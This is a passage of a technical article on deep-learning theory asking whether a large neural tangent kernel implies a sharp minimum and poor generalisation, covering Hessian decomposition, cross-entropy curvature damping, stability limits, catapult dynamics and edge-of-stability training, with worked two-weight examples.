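# Does a large neural tangent kernel mean a narrow minimum and poor generalisation?

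## The kernel, the loss surface and the argument that joins them

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly a neural network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it to describe how training changes the function that a network computes. Theorists have since also used it to gauge the shape of the loss surface, which is the network's training error plotted against every possible setting of its weights. Where the kernel is large, the surface tends to curve steeply, and a network that finishes training there is in a narrow minimum. An idea from the 1990s holds that networks in narrow minima do worse on new data than networks in wide ones. The argument that a very large kernel is a warning sign combines these two claims, and it depends on several steps, each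 with its own conditions.

### What training changes

A network with weights θ computes a function f_θ, the network function, which maps an input x (such as the pixels of an image) to an output (such as a score for "cat"). We assume the output is a single number to keep the notation simple. Changing a single weight usually changes the output for every input.

Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and a training loss that measures how far the outputs are from the answers. Most of the exact results on this subject use the squared loss:

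L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update steps the other way, and the learning rate η scales the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in this process. The process is still difficult to understand because so many of these values interact.

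A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, which brings the squared loss to zero. Large networks often have far more weights than examples, and then many different settings of the weights interpolate. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe these settings as typically forming a connected, high-dimensional region rather than isolated points. The functions in that region all agree on the training data but can differ widely elsewhere, which is why the generalisation gap is of interest. This gap is the difference between error on new data and error on the training data. The training error is zero at interpolation, so the gap equals the error on new data.

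The network function depends on both weights and inputs, so it has two derivatives. Both are called the "Jacobian" and written as J, which causes confusion. The parameter Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In an image classifier, it gives the change in the score when the weights change slightly and the image stays fixed. The input Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input, so it measures how steep the learned function is for fixed weights. If a faint change to a few pixels moves the score for "cat" from 0 to 1, the input Jacobian is large.

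Weight gradients and input gradients can behave differently within one network. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) tracked a matrix of each in the same two-layer linear model. Large learning rates increased the weight-gradient matrix's alignment with the training target much more than the input-gradient matrix's.

### The tangent kernel

Take two inputs x and x′, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at each, and take the inner product:

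Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f_θ(x) · ∇_θ f_θ(x′)

That is the NTK. (With several outputs, Θ(x, x′) becomes a small matrix with an entry for each pair of outputs.) Its meaning comes from following a single step of gradient descent. Under the squared loss, the step moves the weights by −(η/n) Σᵢ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇_θ f_θ(xᵢ). To first order, the output at any input x then moves by

−(η/n) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

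So the correction that the step makes at x in response to the error on training example i is proportional to Θ(x, xᵢ). Correcting the score of one cat picture also shifts the score of another if the gradients at the two pictures point the same way, but not if they are perpendicular. Θ(x, x) is the squared length of the gradient at x, and it limits how far a weight change of a given length can move the output there.

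The training kernel matrix Θ(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. It equals JJᵀ, where J is the parameter Jacobian on the training set. Its size is commonly measured by its top eigenvalue or its trace. The top eigenvalue is the squared response of all the training outputs together to the unit weight change that moves them most. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ), each of which measures the sensitivity of one example. The trace is at least as large as the top eigenvalue and at most n times as large, so "the kernel is large" can mean two rather different things.

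In an infinitely wide network with a linear output layer, the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that the second derivative of the network function with respect to its weights shrinks like one over the square root of the width, while the gradient does not shrink. In the infinite-width limit the function is therefore linear in its weights, so its gradient is constant and the kernel is too. In a finite network the second derivative does not vanish, so every training step changes the gradients and, with them, the kernel.

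### The curvature of the loss

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the loss has no slope, so the Hessian gives the leading approximation to how the loss changes nearby. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Moving a distance δ along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λδ². The loss therefore rises by ε at a distance of about √(2ε/λ), so quadrupling the curvature halves the width of the valley.

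Sharpness here means the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, as in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and much of the recent literature. A sharp minimum in this sense only has to be narrow in one direction. Trained networks are nearly flat in most directions, and Huang and Deng describe the usual pattern as a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero.

The kernel, JJᵀ, concerns the network's outputs and has a row for each training example, while the Hessian concerns the loss and has a row for each weight, of which there may be billions. Under the squared loss, the Hessian is JᵀJ/n plus a term that vanishes at interpolation, where all the errors are zero. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, use the fact that JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. At interpolation, the Hessian's non-zero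 eigenvalues are therefore those of the kernel divided by n.

### Two weights and one data point

The smallest network that shows all of this has two weights in series, f(x) = a·b·x. With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The network fits this example exactly whenever ab = 1. These solutions form a curve in the plane of a and b, which includes the point a = b = 1.

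The derivative of the output with respect to a is bx, and with respect to b it is ax. At x = 1 the gradient is (b, a) = (1, 1), and the kernel is its squared length, a² + b² = 2. With only one training example, the training kernel matrix is the single number 2, which is also its top eigenvalue and its trace. The input Jacobian is the slope of the line, ab = 1.

The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss, which are b² in a, a² in b, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed derivative. At a = b = 1 every entry is 1, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The sharpness is the larger eigenvalue, 2, which equals the kernel at that point.

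The eigenvalue 2 corresponds to the direction (1, 1). Increasing both weights to 1.01 raises the output to 1.0201 and gives a loss of about 0.0002. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction (1, −1). A move of the same length in this direction, to a = 1.01 and b = 0.99, gives an output of 0.9999 and a loss about forty thousand times smaller. This direction is tangent to the curve ab = 1, along which the weights can change without changing the function.

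The same arithmetic applies to larger models. Jiang and colleagues give the kernel of a two-layer linear network with one output as a sum of two terms, one for the weights of each layer, and a² + b² is the smallest case of their formula. Singh and colleagues derive the matching top eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the sum of the squared norms of the two weight matrices when the input features are uncorrelated and have unit scale. An earlier analysis gave the larger of the two squared norms instead of their sum. Singh and colleagues suspect that the error came from treating the Hessian as if the layers did not interact. The two-weight network supports their explanation, because leaving out the mixed derivative gives a sharpness of 1 at a = b = 1 instead of 2.

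If the target is 100 instead of 1, interpolation requires ab = 100. Because a² + b² is never smaller than 2ab, the kernel and the sharpness are both at least 200 at any solution. The smallest possible kernel therefore grows with the slope of the line. But a large kernel does not imply a steep line, since very unequal weights make a² + b² large even when the slope ab is small.

### The argument in four claims

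Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, put these pieces together to explain why gradient descent avoids certain bad solutions. Deep networks can in principle fit their training data with functions that squeeze it through too few dimensions, yet Jacot had never seen training arrive at one that fitted. For the most extreme of these functions, and under a condition on the size of the weights, Jacot proved that the kernel blows up as the dataset grows, "suggesting a narrow minimum". Taken apart and extended to generalisation, the argument makes four separate claims:

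1. A badly behaved, very steep function needs a large kernel.
2. A large kernel makes the loss sharp.
3. Gradient descent does not stay at sharp minima.
4. Sharp minima generalise badly.

Claim 1 starts from a function and draws a conclusion about every set of weights that could produce it, as the inequality a² + b² ≥ 2ab does for straight lines. Jacot treats a kernel that grows in proportion to depth as normal, arguing that no non-trivial function can have a much smaller one. A kernel is "large" if it exceeds that size, and Jacot counts the minimum as narrow. A "badly behaved" function is much steeper than the target, with outputs that rise and fall sharply between neighbouring examples. The comparison is with the target because a slope of 100 is correct when the data lie on a line of slope 100.

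Claim 2 relates the sensitivity of the outputs to the curvature of the loss. For the squared loss at interpolation, this relation is exact. The sharpness is the top eigenvalue of Θ(X, X) divided by n, and the trace of the Hessian is the trace of Θ(X, X) divided by n. Jacot lists both because the top eigenvalue limits plain gradient descent, while the trace describes the bias of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random handful of examples. There is a gap between this claim and the previous one, because the Hessian at interpolation depends on the kernel only at the training inputs. A steep function may have an enormous kernel at some point between those inputs, and that alone does not affect the sharpness.

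Claim 3 is about the optimiser. Near a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, steps of gradient descent overshoot by more each time, so the weights move away. At a = b = 1 the sharpness is 2 and any learning rate below 1 is safe; for the line of slope 100 it has to be below 0.01. "Sharp" in this claim therefore means sharp for a given learning rate, and almost any minimum is stable if η is small enough. The threshold also depends on the optimiser. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, 2026) trained networks with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices at once, and training remained stable well above the corresponding limit.

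Claim 4 is the oldest and the most disputed. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) traces it to a 1997 argument by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that low-curvature regions correspond to simpler models, and to 2017 experiments by Keskar and colleagues in which training on large batches tended to end in sharper minima than training on small ones. The usual intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A small shift raises the loss more for a network at the bottom of a narrow valley than for one at the bottom of a wide valley, because the narrow valley has steeper walls.

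The standard objection, from Dinh and colleagues in 2017, is that rescaling the weights can change sharpness arbitrarily without changing any prediction. Measurements are also mixed. On a small image-recognition task, Čović and colleagues found that sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap among runs of one optimiser at fixed learning rates. Raw sharpness was a poor predictor of the gap across different optimisers, and the expected correlation did not appear when the learning rate followed a schedule.

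Even without the fourth claim, the first three would together explain why training avoids bad functions. Kernel magnitude would not have to predict test error in general. Suppose that every wildly steep fit to some dataset has a sharpness of at least 1,000, and that the learning rate is 0.01, so that gradient descent cannot settle where sharpness is above 200. Training then never returns a wildly steep fit, and the kernel is the reason. Among the networks that training does return, with sharpness between 5 and 200, the kernel may have no relation to test error. A researcher who measured only those networks would then find no correlation and might well dismiss the kernel, although the stability limit had already removed the networks that would have shown one.

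Such an explanation would still be partial, because many functions without steep slopes are wrong too. Jacot also offered an alternative explanation for the missing solutions, that they need larger weights than better-behaved fits do, and acknowledged that the full answer might combine the two, possibly with something else.

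## When a large kernel makes the loss sharp, and when it does not

Calculus can settle only one part of the argument, the step from a large kernel to a sharp loss. The exact relation between the two holds only when the network is trained with the squared loss and fits its training data exactly. Most image classifiers and language models train on a different loss, and many never fit their data exactly. For these models, sharpness depends on two terms in the Hessian, only one of which contains the kernel.

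### Two sources of curvature

Write the training loss as an average of costs, one per example: L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, yᵢ), where zᵢ = f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output. For the squared loss, ℓ is ½(z − y)². The weights affect the cost only through the output, so the chain rule gives the gradient as (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(zᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the cost with respect to the output. Both factors in this sum change with the weights. Differentiating again therefore produces two terms:

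H = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ″(zᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(zᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, JᵀDJ/n, where J is the parameter Jacobian and D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives ℓ″. It includes the curvature of the cost but, as *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) explains, not that of the model. If the network were exactly linear in its weights, this matrix would be the whole Hessian.

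The right-hand sum, the residual term, contains the curvature of the network function itself. Each example contributes in proportion to ℓ′, which for the squared loss is the error zᵢ − yᵢ. The squared loss and cross-entropy both have ℓ″ ≥ 0, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the residual term can add positive or negative curvature.

### Finding the kernel in the Hessian

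Under the squared loss ℓ″ is 1, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is JᵀJ/n, while the training kernel matrix is JJᵀ. The two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the proof takes one line. Suppose JJᵀu = λu with λ ≠ 0. Multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu)

so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. (It cannot be the zero vector, because then JJᵀu would be zero too.) Swapping the roles of J and Jᵀ proves the converse. Here u is a pattern of changes to the n training outputs, and Jᵀu is the corresponding direction in weight space. With a thousand examples and a million weights, JᵀJ has a trillion entries but at most a thousand non-zero eigenvalues, and the much smaller kernel matrix supplies all of them.

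When the network fits the training data exactly, every error is zero and the residual term of the Hessian disappears, so the Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace equal those of the training kernel matrix divided by n.

The network f(x) = a·b·x has two weights, a and b. With a single training example at x = 1 and target y, JᵀJ has b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off the diagonal. The residual term of the Hessian adds ab − y to each off-diagonal entry. When the network fits the example, this term is zero, so the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue is a² + b², which equals the kernel.

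Whether a large kernel makes the loss sharp depends on which measure of its size has grown. Suppose Θ(x, x) = 50 at each of 1,000 training inputs. The trace of the Hessian is then 50, whatever the other kernel entries are. If all the gradients are identical, the kernel has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 50,000 and the sharpness is 50. If they are all perpendicular, the kernel has a thousand eigenvalues of 50 and the sharpness is 0.05. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2019) describes very deep networks that approach each of these extremes. The loss forms a narrow valley in the networks whose gradients line up, and the narrowness fades in those whose gradients become perpendicular.

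### While errors remain

Away from interpolation, the kernel can be a poor measure of sharpness in the two-weight network. With y = 1 and a = b = 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the kernel is 0.5. The Hessian's eigenvalues are −0.25 along (1, 1) and 0.75 along (1, −1). The sharpness is therefore larger than the kernel, and it comes from a direction in which the kernel contributes nothing to the Hessian. At a = b = 0, the kernel is zero and the sharpness is 1. At a = b = 2, the kernel is 8 and the sharpness is 11.

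The residual term can raise or lower the top eigenvalue by no more than the largest absolute value of its own eigenvalues. Under the squared loss, a kernel much larger than n times the residual term therefore makes the loss sharp, even if the fit is poor. Whether this holds in practice depends on how large the residual term is in the networks people train.

The residual is small in very wide networks because, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin showed, the second derivatives of the network function shrink as width grows. For fully connected networks with a smooth activation function, Jacot and colleagues showed that the residual's largest eigenvalue goes to zero as the width goes to infinity, even at the random start of training. The sum of its squared eigenvalues does not go to zero, because the eigenvalues become more numerous as they shrink. The residual's directions also become perpendicular to those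 of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Under the squared loss, the sharpness in this limit therefore equals the top kernel eigenvalue divided by n throughout training, including long before the network fits its data.

Jacot and colleagues compared their formulas with networks of width 5,000 on 256 shrunken images of handwritten digits, averaging over 250 random initialisations. The sums of the first four powers of the Hessian's eigenvalues closely matched the formulas. But the theorem covers only finite training times, and it assumes the outputs are scaled so that the kernel stays fixed. Under the "mean-field" scaling, which divides the output by the square root of the width, the kernel changes during training. The residual then grows relative to the Gauss-Newton matrix by a factor of the square root of the width. Jacot and colleagues suggest that a dominant residual may be typical of networks whose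 kernel changes.

In measurements on ordinary classifiers, the kernel accounted better for the largest Hessian eigenvalues. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) approximated the Hessian spectrum of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights. The spectrum had a broad bulk and a few large outliers, about as many as there were classes. The outliers appeared in nearly the same places in the spectrum of the Gauss-Newton matrix and were absent from that of the residual, which produced most of the bulk. Sharpness is the largest outlier, so it was determined by the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the kernel's part of the Hessian.

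Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, then traced the outliers to differences between classes. The gradients of the outputs, weighted by the predicted probabilities, formed one cluster per class, and the cluster centres were far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. The centres alone were enough to approximate the outliers. Images of one class have gradients that point in similar directions, so their kernel entries add up to one large eigenvalue instead of many moderate ones.

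The residual can still matter. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, point out that it depends on the second derivative of the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. This derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink for ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, but not for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The two gave the same accuracy, 76.8%, on the ImageNet photograph collection. Dauphin and colleagues then added a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which brings the Hessian into each update. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy rose up to a point under GELU but fell under ReLU. When they switched the second derivative on for ReLU and off for GELU in the training software, they found that this controlled whether the penalty helped.

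Language models cannot interpolate in the usual sense, because the same opening words may continue in many ways. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) states that the residual still vanishes when the model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones in every context. Individual errors remain, but they average to zero in each context.

A real model is at best close to that point. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a 150-million-parameter language model behaves like one that is linear in its weights. They froze its Jacobian at a checkpoint, trained the resulting linear model, and compared the fall in loss with that of the real run. At a batch size of 64, a linear model made a tenth of the way through training failed almost at once. One made halfway through stayed within 10% of the real run for about 1% of training, and one made at nine tenths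 did so for the full tenth of training they tested. The network's own curvature therefore seems to matter much less late in training, which is when one would ask what kind of minimum the model has reached.

### Confident classifiers

Classifiers mostly train on cross-entropy. For two classes, the network's output is a logit, a score that the logistic function converts into a probability. The margin m is the logit with its sign chosen so that positive means correct. The probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the cost is −log p. Its second derivative with respect to the logit is

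ℓ″ = p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 1/4, when the network is undecided, and it falls towards zero as the network becomes confident. (The formula that Jacot and colleagues print has a maximum of 1/3, which appears to be a slip.) For a single training example with a kernel of 10,000, the effect on the Gauss-Newton curvature is drastic:

| Margin | p(1 − p) | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
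| 2 | 0.105 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.45 |

Under the squared loss, the curvature would be 10,000 in every row. A confident classifier can therefore have a very large kernel and a nearly flat loss.

With many examples, the Gauss-Newton matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix multiplied on both sides by the square root of the cost's second derivative (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023, *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*). For two classes, each entry Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) becomes √(ℓ″ᵢℓ″ⱼ) Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n. The top eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so a few examples with margins near zero can keep it large. If one example out of a thousand has a margin of zero and Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 10,000, the top eigenvalue is at least 2.5.

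Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, observed the damping during training. They trained one network to tell aeroplanes from cars and another to sort all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In both, the kernel's top eigenvalue, divided by n, kept rising until the end of training. The sharpness rose with it for most of training, then dropped as the margins grew and the second derivatives of the cost shrank. Under the squared loss, which has no such damping, a comparable network's sharpness kept rising except for a brief dip near the start.

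The damping from p(1 − p) outweighs the kernel's growth because it is exponential in the margin. Cohen and colleagues note that gradient descent can enlarge the margins of correctly classified examples just by scaling up the final layer. Doubling that layer's weights raises a margin from 5 to 10 and multiplies the kernel by at most four, but it reduces p(1 − p) by a factor of about 146. Weight decay counteracts this scaling by penalising large weights, and MacDonald and colleagues cite experiments in which it led to minima that were sharper but generalised better.

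However, a minimum with a small Hessian can still be narrow. In the table's last row, the gradient of the output has length 100, the square root of 10,000. If the network is roughly linear nearby, moving the weights by 0.1 in the worst direction lowers the logit by 10, which removes the entire margin. The loss rises from 0.000045 to 0.69, whereas the curvature of 0.45 would suggest a rise of about 0.002. The kernel can still be used to estimate how far the weights can move before the loss rises steeply, which is roughly the margin divided by the square root of Θ(x, x). Sharpness at the minimum does not capture this distance.

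Under the squared loss, a better fit shrinks the residual but not the Gauss-Newton matrix, whereas under cross-entropy it can shrink both. For a correctly labelled example under two-class cross-entropy, ℓ′ has size 1 − p and ℓ″ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so both approach zero together as p approaches 1. A good fit alone is therefore no reason to ignore the residual. This is consistent with Papyan's 2018 measurements, in which the residual was never negligible compared with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

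On CIFAR-10, Papyan found that the Gauss-Newton matrix grew until about the time the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible compared with the residual. This would not happen if the two had shrunk at the same rate. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Cohen and colleagues, in which the top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue remained an excellent approximation to the sharpness while both were falling. Papyan trained for 350 epochs (passes through the data) using small batches and weight decay, whereas Cohen and colleagues used the full training set for each step. It is not clear which of these differences matters.

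### A kernel that does not settle

Cross-entropy has no finite minimum when each label is a single certain class, because a larger margin always lowers the loss further. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) studied what this means for the kernel in two-class problems, using fully connected networks and residual networks (whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it). They compared the kernel of the actual network, at any finite width, with the fixed kernel of its infinite-width limit.

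Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a wide enough network's kernel stays close to the limiting kernel for all time.
2. The smallest eigenvalue of the limiting training kernel matrix, λ₀, is positive, so the actual kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number.
3. Training can then correct every error on the training set, and the loss goes to zero.
4. Zero loss requires infinite logits, which require some weights to grow without bound.
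5. In these architectures the kernel then grows without bound too, so it cannot have stayed close to its limit.

The proof shows that, for some pair of inputs, the gap between the two kernels reaches at least λ₀/(2n²) at some time during training. This bound does not depend on width, so widening the network cannot remove the gap. The bound is tiny, though, at 0.0000005 for 1,000 examples and λ₀ = 1. Yu and colleagues do not prove that the kernel blows up, because the unbounded growth in step 5 follows from an assumption that the proof refutes. In their experiments the kernel did keep growing, including over 100,000 epochs of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, but they leave open whether it tends to infinity.

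If the kernel grows with the margins during long training on cross-entropy, each further increase in the margins would enlarge the kernel while flattening the loss. A large kernel may then simply reflect large margins, which are a poor reason to suspect a badly behaved function.

The effect depends on the logits growing without bound. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) proved that the kernel of a wide network stays nearly constant under cross-entropy if training penalises movement away from the initial weights. The kernel also stays nearly constant without this penalty if every class has a positive target probability, because the best logits are then finite. Label smoothing meets this condition, for example with two classes whose targets are 0.95 for the correct class and 0.05 for the other.

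Label smoothing also restores the link between kernel and sharpness. If a two-class network exactly matches smoothed targets of 0.95 and 0.05 on every example, ℓ′ is zero and the residual vanishes. Every ℓ″ equals 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the sharpness is 0.0475 times the top kernel eigenvalue divided by n. With one example, a kernel of 10,000 gives a sharpness of 475, about a thousand times the value at a margin of 10.

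### Between the training inputs

A kernel that is large only at points between the training inputs does not affect the sharpness. This is true even when the model does not fit the training data exactly, because both terms of the Hessian are sums over training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the training kernel matrix is also evaluated at the training inputs.

To infer a sharp loss from a large kernel, one has to show that the kernel is large at the training inputs, because it can be large elsewhere without making the loss sharp. For example, a ReLU unit in a deep layer can have a negative input at every training example but a positive input in a small gap between two of them. The unit then outputs zero on the whole training set, so multiplying its outgoing weight by 1,000 changes no training output, no gradient at a training input and no entry of the loss's Hessian.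 Inside the gap, the unit's contribution to the function grows by a factor of 1,000, and the part of the kernel that comes from its incoming weights grows by a factor of 1,000,000. Gradient descent on the training loss would not undo the change, because the loss does not depend on that weight.

Curvature can also differ between training and test data in ordinary networks. Papyan computed the Hessian of VGG11's loss on training and test images, and the two Hessians differed clearly in magnitude even after averaging over the number of examples. The loss was cross-entropy, whose curvature depends on the network's confidence, so some of the difference may come from lower confidence on unseen images.

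More data narrows the gaps between training examples, but slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. For n examples spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, MacDonald and colleagues give a bound on the distance from any point to its nearest training example that shrinks roughly as (log n/n)^(1/d). In ten dimensions, going from a thousand examples to a million only about halves the bound.

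## Why gradient descent leaves sharp minima

Gradient descent can move away from a minimum even if it starts very close to it. The length of each step is proportional to the slope, and in a narrow valley the slope rises so quickly that a step can carry the weights past the bottom and up the opposite side, to a higher point than where they started. Whether this happens depends on both the curvature and the learning rate.

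### The limit on a quadratic

Consider a loss with a single weight w and constant curvature λ, L(w) = ½λ(w − w\*)², with its minimum at w\*. The gradient is λ(w − w\*), so one step with learning rate η gives

w_new − w\* = (1 − ηλ)(w − w\*)

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. With λ = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the weight crosses the minimum at each step but lands closer to it. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and an error of 0.001 grows to about 9 in fifty steps.

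With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into separate one-dimensional problems, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. A single eigenvalue above 2/η is therefore enough to drive the weights away from the minimum. A network's loss is not quadratic, but a quadratic usually approximates it well close to a minimum. A minimum is linearly stable if an optimiser that starts close to it stays close under this approximation. For plain gradient descent, a minimum is linearly stable when its sharpness is at most 2/η.

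Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit. Cohen and colleagues give the limit for standard momentum as (2 + 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η at the common setting β = 0.9.

In the two-weight network with target 1, the sharpness at a = b = 1 is 2, so the learning rate must be below 1 for gradient descent to be stable there. At a learning rate of 1.1, a small error along (1, 1) grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. The growth eventually stops because the loss is not quadratic further out. If a and b start out equal and near 1, the output ends up alternating between about 1.25 and 0.66. Gradient descent cannot settle at any other solution on the curve ab = 1 either, because they are all sharper.

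### The cap on the kernel

Because the sharpness at an exact fit is the top kernel eigenvalue divided by n under the squared loss, gradient descent can settle there only if

top eigenvalue of Θ(X, X) ≤ 2n/η

With 1,000 examples and η = 0.01, the cap is 200,000. This limits Θ(x, x) at each training input to 200 if the gradients are all identical, and to 200,000 if they are all perpendicular. Full-batch gradient descent therefore hardly limits the trace.

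Under cross-entropy, the cap of 2/η applies to the kernel weighted by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. This derivative is tiny for confident predictions. For a single example with a margin of 10 and η = 0.01, the Gauss-Newton curvature stays below the cap of 200 until the kernel exceeds 4.4 million. Under squared loss, the kernel itself would be capped at 200 for that example.

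### When the learning rate starts above the limit

A network may start training at a point where the kernel is already too large for the learning rate. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens next in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, using a two-layer linear network. The narrowest case of their model is the two-weight network with target 0, for which the output f = ab and the kernel Θ = a² + b² follow two exact equations:

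f_new = (1 − ηΘ + η²f²) f

Θ_new = Θ + ηf²(ηΘ − 4)

While f is small, the output grows if ηΘ is above 2, as on a quadratic. But the second equation lowers the kernel at every step as long as ηΘ is below 4, and it does so faster the larger the output has become. Starting from an output of 0.1 and a kernel of 3, with η = 1, the equations give:

| Step | Output | Kernel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.005 |
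| 1 | −0.20 | 2.99 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.95 | 0.075 |
| 3 | −0.70 | 2.79 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.20 | 0.415 |
| 5 | −0.34 | 0.71 | 0.058 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 0.33 | 0.009 |

The loss rises eightyfold, the kernel falls well below the limit of 2, and training then converges with a kernel of about 0.18. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. In their model it occurs for learning rates between roughly 2/Θ₀ and 4/Θ₀, where Θ₀ is the initial kernel. The kernel of a wide network hardly changes below that range, and training diverges above it.

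In a wider network, the output has to grow more before the kernel changes appreciably, so the number of steps this takes increases with the logarithm of the width. At infinite width with a fixed number of steps, the kernel never changes and gradient descent cannot escape the instability.

Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three ranges in deep non-linear networks trained on the squared loss, although with ReLU units the upper boundary was nearer 12/Θ₀. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached its best test accuracy in the catapult range. All the runs in that comparison took the same number of steps, so some of the advantage may come from faster training rather than from the smaller kernel.

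### Growth up to the limit

More often, the sharpness starts well below the limit and climbs towards it during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them for every step. The sharpness rose almost continuously, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. At a learning rate of 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, moving further each time. The loss jumped about 215 steps later.

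The loss then began to fall again over longer stretches, though it rose on some steps, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. On a true quadratic, training would have diverged once the sharpness exceeded 2/η. Cohen and colleagues observed this phase, called the edge of stability, in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, under both the squared loss and cross-entropy, and in a small transformer trained on text.

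Training can continue at the edge of stability because large swings in the weights reduce the curvature. Damian, Nichani and Lee traced this to the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which pushes the weights towards flatter regions whenever they oscillate along the sharpest direction. The catapult effect is a single large correction of this kind, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be a continual series of small ones.

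The cause of progressive sharpening is less settled. MacDonald and colleagues attribute it to the network function becoming steeper as it fits the data. Cohen and colleagues offer no explanation but find the effect weaker in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks.

In one experiment, lowering the learning rate of a network whose sharpness had already reached the limit raised that limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new limit. In another experiment, a VGG network trained in steps so small that the limit had no effect, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

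The kernel normally grows during successful training, so growth alone is not a sign of failure. At the edge of stability, we may not be able to infer much about the function from the kernel's final size. Under the squared loss, once the errors are small, the top eigenvalue will be close to 2n/η for any network that has reached the edge, whether it generalises well or badly.

Gradient descent seldom has to escape from a sharp minimum, because sharpness usually rises during training only until it reaches the stability limit. The limit still rules out any function whose smallest possible kernel is above it.

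### Random batches

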